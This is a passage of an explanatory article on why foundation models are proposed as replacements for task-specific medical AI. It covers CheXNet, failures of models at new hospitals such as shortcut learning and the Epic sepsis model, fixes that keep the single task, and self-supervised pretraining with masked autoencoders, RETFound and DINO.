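# Why Foundation Models Are Proposed as Replacements for Task-Specific Medical AI

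## What is a task-specific medical model, and what would replace it?

Medical artificial intelligence is software that turns patient data, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide, a heart tracing or a health record, into something a clinician can use. Most of it consists of task-specific models, each built for one narrow job. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and train a model to reproduce those answers. A model trained this way to detect pneumonia can report whether it is present and nothing else. Since about 2022, many researchers have proposed building medical AI from foundation models instead, which are large models that developers first train on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. Some proponents mean this as engineering advice about where training should start. Others make the much bigger claim that one general system will take over the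 work of hundreds of narrow ones.

### From a chest X-ray to a pneumonia score

CheXNet, a model from Stanford University, is a good example of a task-specific model. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built it to detect pneumonia using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image comes with labels, the answers that the model should learn to give. A program extracted these labels from the radiologists' written reports, and no doctor looked at the images again to produce them. The team counted an image as positive if its labels included pneumonia and as negative otherwise, so the negatives included healthy lungs as well as lungs with a tumour or with fluid around them.

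Extracting labels from reports takes little effort but is somewhat inaccurate. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* reports an estimated accuracy above 90% for such labels. Labelling by hand is so slow that large collections are seldom labelled entirely that way. Physicians annotated 39,053 of the 160,736 images in PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and a model trained on those labelled the rest, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

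The CheXNet team divided its images into three sets, with no patient in more than one. The model learned from the training set (98,637 images). The team used the validation set (6,351) to choose among versions of the model and held back the test set (420) for the final measurement.

The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic in 121 layers. The image enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer gives one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of pneumonia. What the layers do depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training means feeding in images, 16 at a time in this case, computing how far the output falls from the label, and shifting the weights slightly to shrink the error. For an image with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and estimated probability p, the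 error is

error = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Only one of the two terms counts for each image, since y is either 1 or 0. The error is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. The factors w₊ and w₋ correct for the rarity of the disease. w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set, and w₋ is the share of positive ones. If one image in a hundred showed pneumonia, each positive image would weigh 99 times as much as a negative one, and a model that always answered "no" would no longer have a low error.

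To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which the software flags a patient. Two measures then describe how well the flag works: sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 40 of the 50 patients with pneumonia and 95 of the 950 without it. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore only about 30% (40 of 135). Lowering the threshold catches more patients with the disease but also raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the corresponding specificity.

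The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In a version of CheXNet that scores 14 diseases at once, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, so the image labelled as pneumonia got the higher score in about 77 of 100 such pairs. AUCs for the other diseases ranged from 0.73 for infiltration, a vague shadowing of the lung, to 0.94 for emphysema.

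CheXNet became famous for the claim that it beat radiologists, which rests on its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (the imaginary model above would score 0.43). Four Stanford radiologists independently labelled the 420 test images. CheXNet scored 0.435 against their average of 0.387, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084, though one of the four scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet. With no settled truth to score against, the team compared each reader with the other readers' labels, so F1 here measures agreement with other readers more than detection of confirmed pneumonia. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or a side view, both of which they would normally want, so the result is respectable but comes from a restricted test.

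Two restrictions matter more for the argument about replacement. First, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and task-specific models often lose accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. Second, a developer who wants to add a disease that the labels do not cover has to collect new labels and train again. *Super-Generalist* (2026) grants that such specialist models can be very accurate, but lists this expense and their narrow scope as their two main limits. Some labels take far more work than a yes or no. A model that outlines organs or tumours on a scan typically needs training scans on which someone has marked the structure voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel).

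### Pretrain, adapt, reuse

The alternative is to first pretrain a model on a large body of data with few or no labels. The training target comes from the data itself. For example, the model might have to fill in a missing patch of a scan or produce the report that belongs to an image. The useful product is an encoder, rather than the predicted patch or report. An encoder is a network that turns an image, signal or record into a list of numbers (an embedding) in which medically relevant features are ideally easy to find.

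After pretraining, developers adapt the model to a specific task. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a modest number of labelled examples of that task, which changes some or all of the weights. With some models, they can instead leave the weights unchanged and put the task in the input, as an instruction or a few worked examples. Developers can reuse the same pretrained weights for each new task, so the expensive pretraining stage happens only once. de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues (2025) describe this workflow in *Foundation models for radiology*, on behalf of a network of European imaging projects. They expect it to reduce the labelling burden, and to reduce but not eliminate the bias and opacity found in conventionally trained models.

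Some task-specific models already used pretraining and fine-tuning. CheXNet, for example, began as a network that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. Its team replaced the last layer and continued training on X-rays. The foundation model proposal differs in that the pretraining data is broader and mostly unlabelled, and the resulting model is meant to serve more tasks. Comparisons with older models therefore depend heavily on whether those models started from random weights or had a head start from pretraining on photographs.

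### The generalist proposal

The main statement of the ambitious version is *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, a 2023 perspective article in *Nature*. Moor, Banerjee and colleagues use the name generalist medical AI for a class of advanced medical foundation models that did not yet exist, and they expect these models to spread across medicine, "largely replacing task-specific models". The article is a forecast and a research agenda, and it reports no experiment. It defines generalist medical AI by three capabilities.

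First, users can set a new task by describing it. A clinician could ask for the thickness of the gallbladder wall on an ultrasound, in millimetres, even if nobody had trained the model to measure gallbladders. If the task involves something unfamiliar, the clinician could supply examples, such as the histories of ten patients with a newly emerged virus, and ask how likely it is that the current patient has it too. Moor and colleagues' proposal relies on in-context learning, the ability of some models to learn a task from their input without changing their weights.

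The model should also accept any mixture of images, text, laboratory results and other records, and answer in whatever form suits the task, such as a paragraph with a marked-up scan. Earlier models that combined several kinds of data usually required the same fixed set every time. The proposed model would split every kind of data into small units called tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and process them together in a single network.

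The remaining capability, formally representing medical knowledge and reasoning with it, is the most demanding and the least developed in the paper. A conventional model has only statistical associations between pixels and labels. A generalist model would draw on structures such as knowledge graphs (databases of medical concepts and the relations between them) or look up similar past cases, and could then explain a warning by citing the patient's chest injury and falling blood oxygen. Moor and colleagues conceded that no model had all three capabilities, and that the language models that showed some medical reasoning handled only text and were not reliably factual.

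They based their picture of what needed replacing on the medical AI models authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By then the FDA had authorised more than 500, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. In *The promise*, Stanford University's announcement of the article, Michael Moor said that future devices, by contrast, would do "maybe a thousand tasks", including some that nobody had anticipated during development.

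The total has since tripled. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that there are fewer distinct products than entries, because a new version of an old device can get its own entry. They counted 331 authorisations in 2025 alone.

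A count of entries doesn't show how many tasks each device performs, and the devices may be narrow partly for non-technical reasons. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, petitioners complained in October 2025 that manufacturers often cut their products down for the American market and seek clearance for narrowly defined diagnostic tasks because the process is burdensome. The petitioners wanted an easier route, so they had reason to stress the burden. But if they are even partly right, some devices are narrow because of regulation and are not evidence of the limits of task-specific training.

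### Three meanings of "replace"

The word "replace" covers at least three different changes, and each needs a different part of the argument to be true.

The most modest change replaces only the starting point. Developers begin with a pretrained encoder instead of training from scratch, but every task still gets its own fine-tuned model, with its own labels and its own test. For this to be worthwhile, pretraining has to give better accuracy from the same labels, the same accuracy from fewer labels, or a model that works better across hospitals. Developers can test this by training models for the same task on the same labels from the two starting points and comparing the results. No single model has to be good at everything. Task-specific models would remain, and might multiply, since each would be cheaper to make. Moor and colleagues allow for something close to this. Alongside applications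 that use a generalist model's answers directly, they foresee small specialist models that take its internal representations as input and that developers can build cheaply for particular tasks.

A larger change is to use one model with many predefined outputs. A hospital would run a single system that checks each chest X-ray for dozens of findings, instead of dozens of separate products. The case for this depends on whether one set of learned parameters, or shared weights, can handle every task almost as accurately as the best separate model for that task. It does not depend on unlabelled data or on language. The 14-disease version of CheXNet was already a model of this type, and it was trained conventionally, with labels for every disease. Whether combining the tasks reduced its accuracy on pneumonia is unclear, because the team reported F1 for the single-disease version and AUC for the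 14-disease version, on different test images. Because the list of outputs is fixed, testers can still measure sensitivity and specificity for each one, but a fault in the shared weights could affect many outputs at once.

The third change, described in the *Nature* article, is to a generalist model that takes new tasks in plain language, which also removes the fixed list of tasks. Such a model needs everything a many-output model needs, plus in-context learning that works on medical images and signals. That was far from established in 2023, when Moor and colleagues noted that researchers had observed in-context learning mostly in large language models. Developers also need a new way to establish that the model is accurate. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a defined task and a test set of cases with known answers, and nobody can assemble a test set in advance for a question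 a clinician thinks up on the ward. The article lists validation as a separate challenge for this reason, and in August 2026 the FDA was still asking the public how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI.

Existing systems fall between these types. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own product, describes a radiology model that drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical context. This model is much closer to a generalist than CheXNet was, although its makers still chose its task, drafting reports, in advance. The same document describes the field as heavily concentrated on chest X-rays and on models that handle one kind of data.

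Evidence for one of these changes does not necessarily support the others. If a pretrained encoder halves the number of labels a pneumonia detector needs, that is a good reason to use the encoder but little reason to expect that a chatbot can measure a gallbladder wall. Pretrained encoders could also become standard even if generalist models prove untrustworthy on new tasks.

A plain-language interface could also be built on top of narrow models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a system in which a general language model does the reasoning, specialist models interpret the images and physiological signals, and clinicians remain part of the process. A user might type a request much as Moor and colleagues imagined, and a model like CheXNet could still produce the number that came back.

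## Why do task-specific models lose accuracy at new hospitals?

CheXNet's final test was an internal validation, which measures how well a model performs on new patients from the same source as its training data. Models usually score lower on external validation, which uses data from institutions that supplied no training data. The general cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) cites work by Torralba and Efros in which classifiers trained on one popular image collection lost accuracy on another, even though both showed the same kinds of object. It also cites a theoretical result that a model's error on new data is at most its error on the old data plus a term that grows with the difference between the two datasets.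 This is an upper limit, so a large difference makes a large loss of accuracy possible but not certain.

### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ most obviously in their scanners and imaging protocols. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this acquisition shift, and *RadEdit* (2023) lists image resolution, contrast, markings and the patient's position among the things it alters. If one manufacturer's machine renders healthy lung brighter than another's, every layer of a network receives different numbers, so the network may not adjust for the difference as a radiologist usually can. Equipment may explain only part of the lost accuracy. In *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026), a model trained at one site did badly on clips from elsewhere, many of them recorded with a probe of a different shape. Its accuracy on clips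 from linear probes alone was still far below the single-site figure.

Patients also differ between hospitals. One hospital's patients may be older or of different ancestry, so their normal anatomy differs. Disease can also look different, for instance if one hospital mostly sees advanced cases.

A change in the disease rate alone has a more limited effect. In the previous section's example, about 30% of the model's flags were correct when 50 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia. If 300 of 1,000 had it, the same model would flag 240 patients correctly and 70 wrongly, so 77% of its flags would be correct. Its AUC would stay the same, because the pairwise comparison behind it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. If a model's AUC is lower at a new hospital, something besides the disease rate has changed.

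Measured accuracy can also fall because hospitals label images differently, which is easier to overlook. If two hospitals disagreed about which of the same images count as pneumonia, no model could agree with both. A model trained on the first hospital's labels would score lower at the second, even though it classified every image the same way. Fixing this may require experts to relabel some of the data.

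*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much two of these causes, scanner differences and labelling differences, contribute to the loss of accuracy. The models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on scans from four centres, with reference outlines by seven annotators. The researchers divided each loss between the two causes using Shapley values, which average a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Labelling accounted for most of the loss when they changed annotators (7.4% on a measure of overlap between outlines), and scanning accounted for most of it when they changed centres (6.5%). Both figures are averages, and the spread around each was larger than the average, so neither predicts much about a particular pair of hospitals.

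### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The hospital an X-ray came from can be a shortcut. Suppose hospital A has 300 pneumonia cases in 1,000 X-rays, hospital B has 50 in 1,000, and a model trained on both learns only to distinguish the hospitals. It gives every image from A a score of 0.30 and every image from B 0.05.

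Pooling the hospitals gives 350 images with pneumonia and 1,650 without, which makes 577,500 possible pairs. In 285,000 of them (300 × 950) the diseased image comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 35,000 (50 × 700) it is the other way round and the model is wrong. In the remaining 257,500 both images come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half a success:

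AUC = (285,000 + ½ · 257,500) / 577,500 ≈ 0.72

Within either hospital, every pair has tied scores, so the AUC is 0.5. Yet the pooled AUC is not far below CheXNet's 0.768 for pneumonia.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage shortcuts, because the error shrinks whenever the output moves closer to the label, whatever feature the network used. An internal test doesn't reveal the problem either, because the test images contain the same shortcut. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, calls the result underspecification, meaning that the usual tests cannot show whether a model relies on signals that will hold up elsewhere.

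Training on a small dataset from a single hospital makes this problem worse in two ways. With only a few hundred patients, some features will match the diagnosis by chance, and a network with millions of weights can learn them. Adding patients from the same hospital would weaken these chance correlations but would not remove systematic ones. If the hospital always X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model trained on a million of its images will still learn to associate portable X-rays with pneumonia.

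### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

The classic demonstration came the year after CheXNet, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers rebuilt the CheXNet design and trained it on the same public images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or on both. They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana only for testing. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

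| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at one site did significantly worse at the other. Their losses at Indiana were too small to distinguish from chance, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

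The model in the bottom row had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. The worked example above shows how this can happen. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking images by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana, which people often cite as a failure to transfer, is better explained by the inflated pooled score, because the model did at least as well at Indiana as it did within either of its training hospitals.

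Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the token was not essential. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the source with 95% confidence.

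To test whether unequal disease rates lead the model to use the shortcut, the team assembled artificial cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on pooled internal data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise, again because of the 39 cases, but the gap between internal and external scores clearly widened.

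Shortcuts also existed inside a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients. Training a model for one hospital and using it only there therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid shortcuts.

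The study could not separate all the causes. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and many were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the labelling software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. External validation would also fail to expose some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, for example, so a model that detects the tube might score well at every hospital and still miss the condition in the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

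### The Epic sepsis model

Another well-known case is a model that uses health records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes health record software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. The first version was a form of logistic regression that computed a weighted sum of a patient's data and converted it to a risk score. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the weights were fixed.

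Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

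Some of that gap comes from a change in how sepsis was defined and would have appeared even at the same hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores produced after treatment had begun. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides were measuring different things. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which suggests a shortcut. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be of much use.

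Accuracy also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. A study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill and sepsis is rarer.

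### How large is the usual loss?

Famous failures are a biased sample, so systematic reviews are a better guide to what normally happens. The largest is RAISE, by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*. It covered 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. The loss was usually modest. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the fall was 10% or less in 78% of the comparisons, but individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The average combines different measures of performance, so it can't be converted into a number of missed diagnoses.

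*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 algorithms. Performance was lower on external data for 81% of them. The drop was at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 49%, and at least 0.10 for 24%. No study characteristic predicted the size of the drop.

Both reviews may understate the problem because researchers may publish good external results more readily than bad ones. Kelly and colleagues suspected this, and Yu and colleagues' review lists the same concern among its limitations. According to Gao, only 83 of the 6,018 papers that Yu's team reviewed reported testing a model on external data.

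A more recent review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03, but it adds little precision because only six studies from 2022 to 2025 met its criteria. An average can also hide a practical problem. In one of the six studies, a model for detecting neck fractures kept its sensitivity when researchers tested it on older trauma patients (85% before, 86% after), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so the rate of false alarms rose fivefold. That external test had only 100 patients, half of them with fractures.

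Models can lose much more accuracy when they move between countries. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained networks to recognise breast cancer on digitised film mammograms from the United States, then tested them on collections from China, India and the United Kingdom. A conventional network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored an AUC of 0.867 on the American images, but 0.568 on the Chinese, 0.547 on the Indian and 0.630 on the British ones. With the threshold set for 95% specificity, its sensitivity dropped from 47% to between 11% and 14%. All four networks tested abroad, three of them foundation models, lost between 0.165 and 0.320 in AUC.

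This was a severe test because the training images came from one collection and several things changed at once. Cancers made up 40% of the American images, 70% of the Chinese and 16% of the British, and the labels came from different sources. The Chinese images came from digital detectors, while the American and British images were digitised film. The conventional network still lost 0.24 on the British images, so the difference between film and digital cannot explain the whole loss. Gabbualoy and colleagues state that their design cannot show how much each cause contributed.

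### Is the single task to blame?

These results show that models trained on narrow data often fail to transfer. Advocates of foundation models often cite results like these as a reason to move beyond task-specific models. But none of these studies varied the number of tasks while keeping the data the same, so they don't show whether training on a single task contributes to the failure.

The rival explanation is that the models' training data was too small and too uniform. The premise is well supported, since the median study in RAISE had 460 patients and 44% of the studies took their data from a single hospital. If this explanation is right, a model with one output trained on data from 50 hospitals should transfer well, and a model with 50 outputs trained on data from one hospital should not.

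Zech's study partly tests whether training on more tasks prevents the loss of accuracy at new hospitals. The team trained its networks to predict nine findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, in the hope of improving the training overall, but analysed only pneumonia. The networks still lost accuracy between the NIH and Mount Sinai. The eight additional tasks may have reduced the loss, but we can't tell without a version trained on pneumonia alone.

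The data explanation is also incomplete. *DINO-MX* (2025) describes the external test of ICOVAI, a COVID-19 model trained on 1,286 CT scans from several centres. Its score for outlining infected areas still fell from 0.76 to 0.59, although it continued to outline the lungs almost perfectly (0.97). Training on scans from several centres may not be enough if the centres are similar or the finding is subtle. Yu found no study characteristic that predicted the loss, which also counts against a simple explanation based on data. However, the studies differed so much in organ, disease and measure that a real relationship could have stayed hidden.

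On balance, the evidence suggests that the accuracy losses are due more to the models' training data than to their focus on a single task, mainly because developers have reduced the losses without changing the task.

### Repairs that keep the single task

The most direct fix is to train on data from several hospitals. In Suleman and colleagues' review, the two models trained this way lost little performance. One fell from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.91, and the other from 92.3% accuracy to 91.1%. The review also cites a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which models trained jointly, without requiring the institutions to share images, outperformed single-site models on external data. Simply pooling data is risky because, as Zech's experiment showed, when disease rates differ between hospitals, a model can use the hospital an image came from to predict disease. Developers can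 counter this by sampling from each hospital so that the rates match.

Recalibration is cheaper. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its output to the new hospital. If only the disease rate has changed, from r₁ in training to r₂ in use, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × [r₂ / (1 − r₂)] / [r₁ / (1 − r₁)]

Suppose a model trained at hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, gives an image a 50% probability of pneumonia. At hospital B, where 5% of patients have it, the probability corrected for the lower rate is about 11%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that such corrections assume nothing else has shifted, and that remedies for scanner differences fail when the disease rate changes. A hospital therefore has to identify the kind of shift before choosing a remedy.

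This kind of recalibration also cannot raise the AUC within a hospital, because it changes the scores but not their order. The model that had an AUC of 0.547 on the Indian mammograms would still be close to guessing. Gabbualoy's team tried a simple recalibration fitted on the American data. At best, it cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual cancer rates from 40 to 35 percentage points. They concluded that hospitals would need to recalibrate with their own labelled cases.

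The remaining option is to retrain the model locally. Gabbualoy's team cites a mammography model that fell from 0.83 to 0.76 on Australian patients and recovered only after further training on local data. Each hospital system tunes the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version, which still predicts only sepsis, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

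Local tuning can't explain all of the improvement, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method. All four health systems tuned the model before use, so there is no untuned version to compare. Hospitals still differed after tuning. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, and between 74% and 87% of the flagged encounters were false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own test before relying on the model.

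Most of these fixes need labelled examples from more places. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that labelled data from the new hospital is often unavailable, and that making images from different sites look alike instead can erase clinically relevant detail. These limits give advocates of foundation models a better argument than the number of tasks does. Needing labels tends to leave developers with small collections from few hospitals, whereas a method that could also learn from the unlabelled scans in hospitals' archives would have far more varied data.

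## How can a model learn from medical data without labels?

Self-supervised learning pretrains a model on targets taken from the data itself, so developers can use the unlabelled material in hospital archives. They can train a network to predict a hidden part of an image, to produce similar representations of different crops of the same image, or to predict the next event in a health record.

### Predicting the hidden parts of an image

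He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, worked out the version that RETFound, a well-known model for eye images, later adopted. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. The program removes 147 of them (75%) at random and passes the other 49 to the encoder, along with their positions. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update the numbers for each patch using the numbers for all the others. A second, smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output, adds a placeholder for each missing patch and predicts the missing pixels. The error is the average squared difference over the hidden patches:

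error = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

xᵢ is an actual pixel value, x̂ᵢ is the prediction, and n is the number of hidden values. For a colour image, n is 112,896 (147 patches of 256 pixels in three colours). By comparison, the pneumonia version of CheXNet learned from one label per image. After training, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

The method hides most of each image because neighbouring patches look alike, and a network could fill a small gap by extending the nearest lines and colours without registering what the image shows. Language models that learn by filling gaps typically hide only about 15% of the words, because a missing word is harder to guess from its neighbours. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder's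 weights. Its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as they increased the hidden share to around 75%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave 84.9%, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained from scratch. The difference in accuracy between the probe and fine-tuning suggests that much of the useful information was present in a form that a simple classifier couldn't use.

The squared error also affects what the encoder learns. When a hidden patch could contain several things, predicting their average gives the lowest expected error. A network filling in a patch of retina will therefore tend to predict ordinary retina unless the visible patches suggest something else. If an eye's only haemorrhage lies entirely inside a hidden patch, the network has little chance of predicting it. But an eye with several visible haemorrhages is likely to have more, so an encoder that captures the visible ones can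 improve the predictions slightly.

### RETFound

In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 1.6 million unlabelled eye images. They trained one model on 904,170 photographs of the retina and another on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. Nearly 90% of the images came from 37,401 patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. That is about 39 images per patient, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

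Both models started from weights that a masked autoencoder had learned on everyday photographs. The team then trained them for 800 passes through the medical images, hiding 75% of each retinal photograph or 85% of each OCT scan. This took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. For each medical task, they then added a small classifier and fine-tuned the model on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took about 70 minutes per 1,000 images on one cheaper processor.

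On three public collections of images graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, RETFound scored AUCs of 0.943, 0.884 and 0.822. It also predicted whether wet macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, would spread to a patient's second eye within a year, with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.830 for the same network pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. When RETFound used a retinal photograph to predict illness elsewhere in the body over three years, its AUCs were 0.794 for heart failure, 0.754 for stroke, 0.737 for heart attack and 0.669 for Parkinson's disease. For heart failure, it beat the other pretrained networks with only 10% of the labelled training data. All the networks in these comparisons had the same large architecture, so the study didn't show whether a smaller one would have done as well.

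Two of the team's own checks give reason for caution. Patients who go on to have heart attacks are older on average, and age shows in the retina. When the average ages of the two groups differed by 5.3 years, a formula using only age scored 0.63, better than both networks pretrained only on everyday photographs. RETFound's score stayed stable as the team narrowed the age gap, so it wasn't just estimating age. Performance also fell on outside data. For stroke, the AUC from retinal photographs dropped by 0.16, to about 0.59, on volunteers from UK Biobank, a national research collection whose participants and cameras differed from those at Moorfields.

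RETFound could still redraw the optic nerve and the large vessels when 75% of a photograph was hidden. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to represent areas related to disease, but redrawing large structures is weak evidence that it can represent tiny lesions. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review, suggests that pixel prediction may be particularly good at capturing the fine texture of small-vessel damage, but adds that nobody appears to have tested this directly. Zhou's team compared masking with other self-supervised methods and found that masking did better on most tasks. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result because some of the alternatives also used different network designs and training settings.

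Other researchers soon adopted the model. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that finalists in a 2024 contest on monitoring macular degeneration widely used RETFound and a similar biomedical model. The finalists' results were much worse on scans from an Algerian clinic, although that test had only five patients.

### Matching two views of the same image

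Predicting pixels forces a network to spend effort on detail that may not matter. Self-distillation avoids this by asking for agreement between descriptions of an image. In DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, two networks with the same design look at different crops of one image. One network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher. (Contrastive learning also compares views of an image, but typically pushes different images apart as well.)

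The program cuts two large crops from each image, each usually covering more than half of it, and several small ones. It also randomly changes their colours and blurs them. The student processes every crop, but the teacher processes only the large ones, so the student often has to work out from a small piece how the teacher will describe most of the image. Each network produces a long list of scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The outputs have no assigned meaning, unlike CheXNet's "pneumonia". For a teacher's probabilities Pₜ and a student's Pₛ, the error is

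error = −Σₖ Pₜ(k) · log Pₛ(k)

where k runs over the outputs. Training adjusts only the student's weights to reduce this error. The teacher follows slowly:

teacher weights ← λ · teacher weights + (1 − λ) · student weights

λ starts at 0.996, so at first the teacher's weights move 0.4% of the way towards the student's at each step. The teacher therefore behaves like an average of many recent versions of the student, and Caron and colleagues found that it outperformed the student throughout training.

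The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, and the encoder would learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It happens when the networks either put all the probability on the same output dimension for every image or always spread it evenly across the dimensions.

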